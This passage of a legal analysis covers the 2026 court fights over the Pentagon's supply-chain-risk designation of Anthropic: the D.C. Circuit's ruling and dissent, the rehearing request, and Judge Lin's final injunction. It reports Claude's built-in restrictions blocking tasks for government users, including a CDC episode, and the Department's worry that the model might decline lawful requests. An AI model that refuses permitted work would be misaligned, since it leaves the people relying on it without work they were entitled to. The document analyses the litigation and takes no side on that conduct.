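### Straight to an appeals court

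Congress gave the D.C. Circuit the sole power to review exclusions under section 4713, so Anthropic filed a petition there on March 9, the same day it sued in San Francisco. No trial judge examined the petition first. Neither court could overrule the other, because Judge Lin had no authority over section 4713 and appeals from her decisions go to the Ninth Circuit.

Two days later Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the designation, with evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. On April 8 all three judges denied the request but agreed to hear the case quickly. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Department obtained vital AI technology during an active military conflict. They also called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for the determination,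 in a passage reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

That order concerned only what should happen while the case was pending. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson joined it and later sided with Anthropic.

At the argument on May 19, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both appointed by President Trump, asked whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth. Henderson, whom President George H. W. Bush appointed, called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", Bloomberg Government reported, and said that "for the life of me" she saw no evidence of maliciousness by Anthropic.

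On June 3, after the argument and a day before the government's extra brief was due, the Department refused Anthropic's request to reconsider the designation. The government then urged the judges to decide the case instead of dismissing it as premature, according to MLex's *US DoD rejects reconsideration of Anthropic supply chain risk determination* (2026). Anthropic filed a second petition against the June decision, and the court combined the two cases. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) describes this petition as a protective measure. The majority later used the June refusal to excuse the lack of advance notice.

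### The decision of September 25

Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. They rejected all of Anthropic's claims and held that the Department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Henderson's dissent addressed only the meaning of the statute.

| Question | Lin, under section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, under section 4713 | Do the statutes explain the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
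| Does the law require bad intent? | Yes | No | Yes, on the majority's reading |
| Are an opaque model and lost trust enough? | No, without a reason to expect sabotage | Doubt about whether Claude would perform as needed was enough | Mostly |
| How much should judges defer? | Even "maximum deference" could not save the designation | Weighing the risks of new technology is the Secretary's job | Partly |
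| Did Hegseth properly rule out milder measures? | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Could Anthropic's chance to respond wait? | No | Yes | Partly |
| Was speech the cause? | Yes, it was a substantial factor | No, the cause was the refusal of a contract term | No |

### Does "manipulate" require bad intent?

The majority read the definition literally. Anthropic is a "person", and it decides through training what Claude will and will not do. If an officer asks for help with something Anthropic trained Claude to refuse, the company has arguably manipulated the product's design to "deny" one of its functions.

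Bot Mutiny reports that Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". So even the court that upheld a designation did not call Anthropic a saboteur. Under this reading, the Department did not need the claim in Michael's memo that the company was a "hostile party".

Henderson read "manipulate" more narrowly because it appears in a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions. In that context, she wrote, the word covers intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. She concluded that Congress had not meant the law to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. Lin had similarly interpreted section 3252 as covering only covert acts and hacks.

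The statutory text is less favorable to Anthropic here than in Lin's case because it uses "manipulate" rather than "subvert." "Subvert" nearly always implies hostility, but people can manipulate a spreadsheet innocently. Congress also attached "maliciously" to only one of the listed acts, which would have been unnecessary if all of them required malice.

But the phrase "any person" supports the majority's reading less than it first appears to, because it defines who can pose a risk without defining what that person has to do. Even on Henderson's reading, "any person" would include a disgruntled programmer at an honest company, and Congress might have dropped "adversary" only so that agencies would not have to prove a link to a hostile power.

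The larger problem with the majority's reading is that every manufacturer shapes what its product can do. Suppose a company sells an agency a translation program designed to reject very large files. That design denies the agency a use it might want. If that is enough to meet the definition, the definition no longer does much to separate dangerous suppliers from ordinary ones. The agency head would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary to protect national security, but the remaining limits on his power depend heavily on his own judgment.

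Henderson worried that this would force Anthropic's replacement to agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". The threat would be credible because AI developers generally train their models to refuse some requests.

Frazier, who criticized the majority's use of a dictionary, suggests looking at what members of Congress said when they passed the law. He accepts that such statements are not decisive and that some observers had predicted courts would stop using them. But he notes that Supreme Court justices with different approaches have recently been willing to look beyond the text. If the full D.C. Circuit does the same, the statements could help Anthropic, because "manipulate" has two plausible meanings and a dictionary cannot show which one Congress meant.

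Henderson's reading fits the list better and keeps the law limited to a recognizable subject. But the majority's reading is not absurd, and a judge could accept it while agreeing with everything Lin wrote about section 3252.

### What made Claude a risk?

Once the majority had removed intent from the definition, the Department only had to show that Anthropic's choices might keep Claude from doing what the military needed, without explaining why Anthropic might sabotage its own product. The D.C. Circuit gave three main reasons for thinking they might.

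The first was Anthropic's account of how it trains Claude. The company admits that it builds restrictions into the model, such as a refusal to help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It also trains Claude to follow its constitution, which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, described as "a set of normative principles" that include respect for privacy and political freedom. Katsas also quoted Amodei, who had written that this training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". Anthropic presents these qualities as safety features, but to a commander they could mean that Claude might decline an order for reasons the Department had no part in choosing.

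Lin had also relied on Kaplan's evidence, but she was asking whether Anthropic could interfere with a model after delivery. The majority focused more on what Anthropic does before delivery, which the company has never denied.

Second, Katsas wrote that the built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". Lin had seen no sign of malice in one such episode, at the CDC. Both courts could be right about what it shows, because an open refusal is poor evidence of planned sabotage but direct evidence if the legal question is whether Claude might refuse a lawful request. However, the CDC was not using Claude Gov, the military's version, so the episode is weak evidence of how often that version would refuse.

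The courts did see the facts differently on the third reason, the executive's question about a military operation. Katsas described a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an "ongoing overseas military operation", which left the Department unsure whether the model would perform as intended. Lin had found too little evidence in the record to show what the executive meant.

According to Bot Mutiny, the majority acknowledged Anthropic's suggestion that the episode was a misunderstanding. It also cited press reports, which Anthropic had put in the record, that the company had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the capture of Maduro. If this is the same episode, "ongoing" is doubtful, because in other accounts the question came after the raid. The majority's reasoning also needs another step, because an executive's question about a contract does not affect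 how a deployed model behaves, and the contract limits were not built into Claude Gov.

Anthropic argued that it had no kill switch and could not change a model once the military was using it. The majority answered that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and would need new versions, each shaped by Anthropic. Lin had accepted this too, but thought the Department could protect itself by testing each new version and rejecting it if necessary.

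Each court left out part of the problem. The military can protect itself from a new model by rejecting it, but it would then fall behind, and Lin gave this drawback little attention. The majority's answer applies to every AI company, since a rival's next model could also arrive with new restrictions.

Anthropic differed from other developers in refusing to accept "all lawful uses", a term that Axios reported others had agreed to. A supplier that reserves the right to refuse is more likely to withhold something later than one that has promised not to, even if it would never do so in secret. So under the majority's definition, the Department had a rational basis for treating Anthropic differently.

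The D.C. judges also deferred to the Department more than Lin did because more of their case depended on officials' judgment. If the law covers any risk that a model will not perform, officials have to decide how much unreliability the military can tolerate, and judges are badly placed to make that decision for them. Lin had no similar decision to respect, since she found no evidence of sabotage for officials to weigh. But the statutes don't seem to fully explain the courts' different attitudes. In April the D.C. judges had already been reluctant to manage the Department's AI purchases in wartime, while Lin examined much more closely where the Department's reasons came from.

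### Did milder measures get a fair hearing?

Both laws require the same finding about less intrusive measures, but the courts reached opposite conclusions. Lin called Hegseth's statements on this point boilerplate and found no analysis behind them. The majority wrote that Hegseth had chosen "a clean break" over the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every possible use of Claude by each of the Department's main contractors.

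This is a version of the argument about subcontractors that Lin had refused to accept. The concern is sensible because officials might have needed months to find out which contractors' products contained Claude.

Yet judges are normally supposed to uphold an agency's decision only on grounds the agency itself relied on, so a good reason is not enough unless the official considered it at the time. Unlike Lin, the D.C. Circuit also had the June refusal to reconsider before it, which may have given a fuller explanation than the March papers. If it did not, the majority was lenient with the Department on a step that Congress wrote into both laws.

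The Department also gave itself up to six months to stop using Claude, which is hard to reconcile with the "clean break." It had time to ask its contractors where they were using the model, and it could have frozen new purchases in the meantime.

### Could notice come afterwards?

Hegseth justified skipping the advance notice in what Anthropic calls "a single conclusory sentence" about urgency.

The majority did not resolve this dispute because it considered any mistake harmless. The Department had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, the company had responded, and the Department had rejected its challenge on June 3. The judges wrote that Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge" and so could no longer show that an earlier hearing would have helped.

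In the Hesai case in August, a different panel of the same court had refused to excuse missing notice in this way. The next day, Anthropic told the judges about a new decision, probably that one. The majority could distinguish the cases because the Department had actually rejected Anthropic's arguments, so the judges did not have to guess how it would have responded to them.

But the Department gave that refusal three months after Hegseth had publicly called his decision final, and two weeks after government lawyers had defended it before the same judges. An official in that position has strong reasons not to change his mind. If his later refusal can make up for the missing notice, an agency could skip the advance hearing, hold one afterwards, reject whatever the company says and face no consequences. Congress presumably required advance notice because officials are more willing to listen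 before they have committed to a decision.

Anthropic also raised the same issue under the Constitution. The majority held that the need to move quickly allowed the Department to notify the company after excluding it, and that the Department had then done so promptly and given Anthropic a fair chance to object. Lin had found no emergency, because the Department controls when it installs a new version of Claude.

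Some of the difference comes from the statutes. Section 4713 has an exception for urgent cases and requires notice "as soon as practicable" afterwards, so a court could more easily treat a later hearing as part of a lawful procedure. But a statute cannot lower what the Constitution requires, and the courts also disagreed on the facts about whether Hegseth had time to hear from Anthropic before acting.

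Lin has the better argument here. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to sign a contract, and could have used those days to tell it why he thought Claude was dangerous. The Department then kept using the model for months. Stopping contractors from building Claude into more systems might have been urgent, especially during a war, but the Department could have paused that work while Anthropic wrote its reply.

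### Was speech the cause?

Both courts had many of the same posts and documents before them when they considered the First Amendment claim. The D.C. Circuit agreed with Lin that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, and that the designation was serious enough to count as retaliation if speech had caused it. But the judges found "no causal connection" between the speech and the designation, in a passage of the opinion reproduced by Reason.

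Katsas based this mostly on the order of events, and wrote that "the nub of this dispute was contractual." Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, but the Department hired it in 2025 and tried to expand the relationship. In January 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for safeguards on AI weapons in democracies, and the Department kept negotiating. It acted only after Anthropic had definitively rejected "all lawful uses."

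That is a strong argument against the claim that officials were punishing Amodei for his general opinions. It is weaker against Lin's theory that they were punishing him for taking the contract dispute public. Anthropic had been refusing the Department's terms in private since the fall of 2025, also without punishment. Amodei's February 26 statement contained both the final refusal and the public criticism, so the timing alone cannot show which one Hegseth was responding to. Katsas's timeline also stops at March 3, the day before Michael told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

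Hegseth's ultimatum, which came with no demand for silence, is better evidence for the majority than the timeline.

The judges also interpreted Hegseth's language differently. Lin treated phrases such as "sanctimonious rhetoric" as direct evidence of his motive, while Katsas wrote that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether the executive has acted lawfully. Katsas pointed out that the same post demanded "full, unrestricted access" to Claude and described Anthropic's conduct as a lesson in how not "to do business" with the Pentagon.

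His caution has some merit, since politicians often insult companies they also have real disputes with. But it does not account for the Michael memo, a formal document that also counted Anthropic's publicity against the company.

Two differences between the cases may have influenced the outcome. First, Lin was reviewing the President's order to all agencies and the secondary boycott along with a designation, and measures that broad are difficult to explain as a response to one contract term. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only Anthropic's exclusion from one department's supply chain. Second, the courts framed causation differently. Lin asked whether speech was a substantial motivating factor and then required the government to prove it would have done the same anyway, while the D.C. Circuit majority asked whether Anthropic had proved that speech caused the exclusion.

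Neither difference removes the conflict. Lin held that Anthropic's speech had motivated the section 3252 designation too, and Hegseth made both designations at the same time, for reasons largely from the same memo. He is unlikely to have signed one to punish Anthropic and the other for purely contractual reasons. Henderson did not address the question because the exclusion was unlawful anyway on her reading of the statute.

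### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the three judges to reconsider or, if they would not, for the full court to rehear the case, which is called a rehearing en banc. The full court rarely grants such requests, and only if a majority of its active judges votes to do so. Anthropic had to show that the decision conflicted with earlier rulings or raised "questions of exceptional importance".

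It made four arguments, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026):

- The majority's definition gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without any sign of hostility or a bad motive.
- Congress required notice in advance, and the judges should not have excused its absence as harmless.
- The court's own precedents require notice before a national security designation unless the government shows a particular need to delay. Anthropic says it received "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations".
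- The judges found no retaliation despite what Hegseth had written, and their conclusion conflicts with Lin's.

The argument about precedent may help Anthropic most in getting a rehearing, since appeals courts try to keep their decisions consistent and Hesai had won its case only five weeks before Anthropic lost. The conflict with Judge Lin's ruling carries less weight because a trial judge in another part of the country does not bind the D.C. Circuit. The first argument has the widest consequences. Anthropic warned that the ruling would expose other American businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

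Anthropic also reminded the judges of its support earlier in the case, when fifteen outside briefs had backed the company and one had backed the government. The D.C. Circuit's list of the company's supporters included former Defense Secretary Leon Panetta, retired senior military officers, 149 former judges, employees of OpenAI and Google, and a group of Catholic moral theologians. The number of briefs is not a legal argument, and several came from groups with commercial or political interests. But the former defense officials were unlikely to be indifferent to military needs, and employees of two of Anthropic's main competitors thought the government's power should have limits.

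Bot Mutiny reported that the Pentagon told CNBC it does not comment on pending litigation. The Pentagon's silence in court would also mean little, because federal appeals rules let the winning side answer a petition for rehearing only if the court asks it to.

On November 20, while the petition was undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive.

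Those cases show that the full court is willing to correct a panel on questions of executive power, but estimating Anthropic's odds would also require counting the petitions the court turned down. Anthropic has some unusual advantages, including a dissent from a judge appointed by a Republican president and a recent decision on notice that weighs against the panel's ruling. Even so, a rehearing might not change the result. The full court could adopt Henderson's definition and rule for Anthropic without deciding the constitutional questions, or it could keep the majority's definition and decide only that Hegseth should have heard from Anthropic first.

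## What did the ruling change in practice?

The August ruling made the effects of the March injunction permanent. Civilian agencies may use Claude despite the President's order, and military contractors may use it in their non-military work. The ruling did little to bring Claude back into the military, because the parallel designation under section 4713 stayed in force and the Department of War was already moving to other suppliers.

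### What Lin ordered

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave its reasons in the 59-page ruling and put the terms in a separate order. Jones Walker (2026), a law firm, describes this as an "order of final relief" that accompanied the ruling. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, it did three things:

- It declared that the government's actions violated the First Amendment, the Due Process Clause and the Administrative Procedure Act.
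- It vacated the section 3252 designation, the secondary boycott and the steps other agencies had taken to carry out the Presidential Directive.
- It permanently barred the government from implementing, enforcing or giving effect to the two directives.

A declaration settles what the law is between the parties but doesn't order anyone to act. The government objected that a court cannot issue one against the President. Lin answered that Trump was not a party to the case and that she was only stopping agencies from carrying out unlawful measures. The Supreme Court took the same approach in the 1952 steel case, where the order bound President Truman's commerce secretary and not Truman.

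The government also argued that Lin could not grant both vacatur and an injunction for the same harm. It relied on *Monsanto* (2010), in which the Supreme Court said that an injunction is unwarranted if the "less drastic remedy" of vacatur is enough. Lin did not decide whether that rule applies when a company brings constitutional and statutory claims together. She found that vacatur would not be enough anyway, because it would give Anthropic no relief on its constitutional claims against the Presidential Directive.

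Under the injunction, Treasury officials who repeated their decision to drop Claude would risk being held in contempt of court. If Lin had only cancelled that decision, without an injunction, the instruction in Trump's post for every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology would have remained in place, and the Treasury could have made the same decision again the next morning.

The agencies had stopped enforcing the ban by then, but only because Lin had ordered them to in March. She noted that the government still defended its actions and would not agree to an injunction against repeating them.

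### Why she did not leave the designation in place

The government asked Lin to send the designation and the Hegseth Directive back to the Department without cancelling them. Courts in the western states decide whether to do so by weighing how serious the agency's errors are against the disruption cancellation would cause. In a 2012 case Lin cited, the appeals court left a flawed environmental decision in force because cancelling it could have caused regional blackouts.

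Lin saw no comparable danger. Her preliminary injunction had already blocked the designation for five months, and the government had not shown that this created a national security risk or caused any other harm. The errors were also serious, and further paperwork could not give Hegseth the power to order a boycott.

The five months are persuasive evidence, but less so than they appear, because the section 4713 designation was in force throughout and still gave the Department a legal basis for excluding Anthropic from its purchases. Nobody observed what would have happened without any designation.

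According to the Clearinghouse, the relief order also remanded the section 3252 designation, so the Department may consider again whether to designate Anthropic. It would have to start without a designation and give a lawful reason for a new one.

The government's last request was for a seven-day "administrative stay", a short pause that gives a higher court time to consider a longer one. Lin had allowed seven days in March, but she refused in August because the government had had "ample opportunity to identify any harms" from obeying her earlier order in the five months since, and had shown none.

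### How much was at stake for Anthropic?

To get a permanent injunction, Anthropic had to show that it had suffered an injury money could not repair, and that fairness and the public interest favored an order. Lin held that the violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights was itself such an injury. Evidence of lost business also supported that conclusion.

Anthropic said in a sworn statement that if the full measures took effect, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon. It expected its total 2026 revenue to fall by "multiple billions of dollars". The government offered no evidence against these figures.

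Some customers had begun to leave before the March injunction. Defense contractors were reviewing their reliance on Claude, and many were looking for ways to stop using it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them, and investors raised similar concerns. TechSpot reported that, by Anthropic's estimate, customers had cancelled, shortened or delayed contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Court documents showed that OpenAI and other rivals were preparing to take over parts of Anthropic's federal business.

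Trade associations told Lin in a brief that their members had suffered too, with "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Some companies had to rebuild products they sold to the government, and others did not know what the rules required if Claude had helped produce something already in their products.

The government replied that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that the company had not yet lost its federal contracts. Lin again attributed this to her preliminary injunction, and nothing in the record suggested that the company would stay safe without it.

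She was probably right about the boycott and the government-wide ban, which the injunction had stopped. But the injunction had never stopped the section 4713 designation, and Anthropic had grown despite that designation. The company could apparently survive exclusion from the Department's own purchases. The larger danger came from measures that made unrelated customers afraid to deal with it. Anthropic's estimate of billions in losses was also a forecast with a wide range, made by an interested party. Lin could accept it because nobody had contradicted it, and her finding of a constitutional injury did not depend on the exact amount.

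### Which other agencies had acted unlawfully?

Anthropic had also challenged each agency's own order to stop using Claude. The outcome depended on whether the agency had made a final decision.

| Result on this claim | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Anthropic won | War, Treasury, State, Energy, Homeland Security, General Services Administration, Office of Personnel Management, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Federal Housing Finance Agency |
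| The government won because the agency's steps were not shown to be final | Health and Human Services, Commerce, Veterans Affairs, Securities and Exchange Commission, NASA |
| The government won because the agency took no part | Apparently the Executive Office of the President, Federal Reserve Board, National Endowment for the Arts and Social Security Administration, the other agencies Anthropic sued |

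The agencies in the first group had clearly reached decisions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to use Claude on February 28, saying its use was "strictly prohibited". The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency sent Anthropic stop-work orders. Lin treated such decisions as orders with legal consequences because they ended Anthropic's chance of doing business with each agency.

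Veterans Affairs, by contrast, suspended Claude only "until further guidance is received", and officials at Health and Human Services told staff to look for possible alternatives. The distinction is less clear at the Securities and Exchange Commission, where staff were told to "pull Claude off the website" so that nobody could use it, which sounds about as final as the firewall blocks at Homeland Security. But Anthropic had to prove that each agency had made a final decision, and Lin thought the documents did not prove it.

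The five agencies in the second group gained little from the part of the case they won. They lost on the First Amendment and due process claims, so they may not cut off Claude on the President's orders.

An exception that could matter more is the Federal Housing Finance Agency's work as conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant mortgage companies that the agency controls in that role on the government's behalf. The injunction does not cover this work because Anthropic never answered the government's argument that a federal law prevents courts from interfering with it.

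### What the Department may still do

Like the March order, the August ruling does not require anyone to buy Claude. Agencies can still choose another supplier and end their contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

Whether an agency may drop Claude therefore depends on its reason. It may do so because a rival's model is cheaper, performs better or comes with terms that suit it, but not to carry out Trump's directive or to punish Anthropic for its speech. This will be hard to enforce, since an official who wants to please the President can cite price as the reason. In February the agencies openly said they were following Trump's orders, but officials who have read the August ruling will probably be more careful about what they put in writing.

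The Department was well into replacing Claude before Lin ruled. In June, Emil Michael said the move was about two-thirds complete and that OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini were going onto classified networks with little disruption, according to MeriTalk. The Department's lawyer had told Lin it expected to finish by September 30. If it did, it stopped using Claude five days after it won in the D.C. Circuit.

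MeriTalk reported that defense contractors also had to remove all Anthropic software from their networks by September 29, and attributed this to the President's directive. Lin had blocked the directive, so it could no longer justify that deadline. The section 4713 designation could justify one for systems a contractor uses to do the Department's work, but a contractor's network may also run its payroll and serve its private customers. A contractor that removed Claude from its whole network would be doing voluntarily much of what the unlawful boycott had required. Some companies may do so anyway, since using one approved AI model everywhere is simpler than keeping the Department's work separate from their other work.

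### Who could use Claude in December 2026?

The two court decisions together leave users in different positions. The table shows where they leave three users discussed earlier: the contractor building a command system, the maker of Army uniforms and the Treasury.

| User | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Department of War, buying Claude for its own systems | Anthropic is excluded under section 4713 |
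| A contractor that builds Claude into a command system for the Department | Not allowed, because Anthropic may not be a subcontractor |
| The same contractor's engineers, using Claude under a general license to write code for the system | Unclear, and risky without the Department's agreement |
| The uniform maker, using Claude for its accounts | Allowed |
| The Treasury | Allowed, but free to choose another supplier for a lawful reason |
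| A company with no federal work | Allowed, as it always was |

The engineers' position is the hardest to determine. A license that a contractor buys for general use isn't obviously one of the subcontracts that the section 4713 designation forbids. But Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) says the D.C. Circuit's decision supports restrictions on contractors' use of Claude "for Pentagon work", which would include the engineers' code. The Department had also claimed in March that it could forbid such use without the section 3252 designation. A cautious contractor would keep Claude out of its Pentagon projects until the Department said otherwise, and could still use Claude for everything else.

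The National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos doesn't fit neatly into the table because the agency is part of the Department. It is unclear whether the agency had an exception.

The D.C. Circuit's judgment had probably not taken formal effect by early December. An appeals court's decision normally takes effect when the court issues its mandate, and under the federal appeals rules a timely request for rehearing delays the mandate. Anthropic requested a rehearing on October 13, within the 45 days allowed when the government is a party, and the case was still open in mid-November.

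The delay doesn't help Anthropic much, because the designation had been in force since March and never depended on the judgment. When the court denied Anthropic's challenge in September, it preserved an existing ban on military contracts. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) is accurate in that sense.

If the full court strikes down the section 4713 designation and the August ruling stands, neither designation will remain. The Department could still decline to buy Claude, but it would need an ordinary contracting reason to keep Anthropic out of its contractors' products.

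### The appeals in California

The government's appeal of the March injunction (Ninth Circuit No. 26-2011) was still open in October but had largely lost its purpose. The Ninth Circuit had paused the appeal in April and told the government to file a motion within 21 days after the D.C. Circuit resolved its case. That deadline was October 16 if the September decision resolved the case, but the 21 days had not yet begun if the D.C. Circuit must first deal with the rehearing request.

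Either way, a final judgment replaces a temporary injunction, so the Ninth Circuit would normally have nothing left to decide in that appeal. To overturn Lin's conclusions, the government would have to appeal the August ruling itself. The 60-day deadline for doing so was October 26, unless it was extended. The Clearinghouse's account of the case, revised a week before that date, lists no such appeal.

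If the government did not appeal in time, it can no longer challenge the permanent injunction by ordinary means. Even if it did appeal, the agencies must follow the injunction unless a court suspends it. A reversal would revive the government-wide ban and the boycott. The Treasury and the uniform maker would lose more from that than the Department's own suppliers, who must keep Claude out of their military products in any case.
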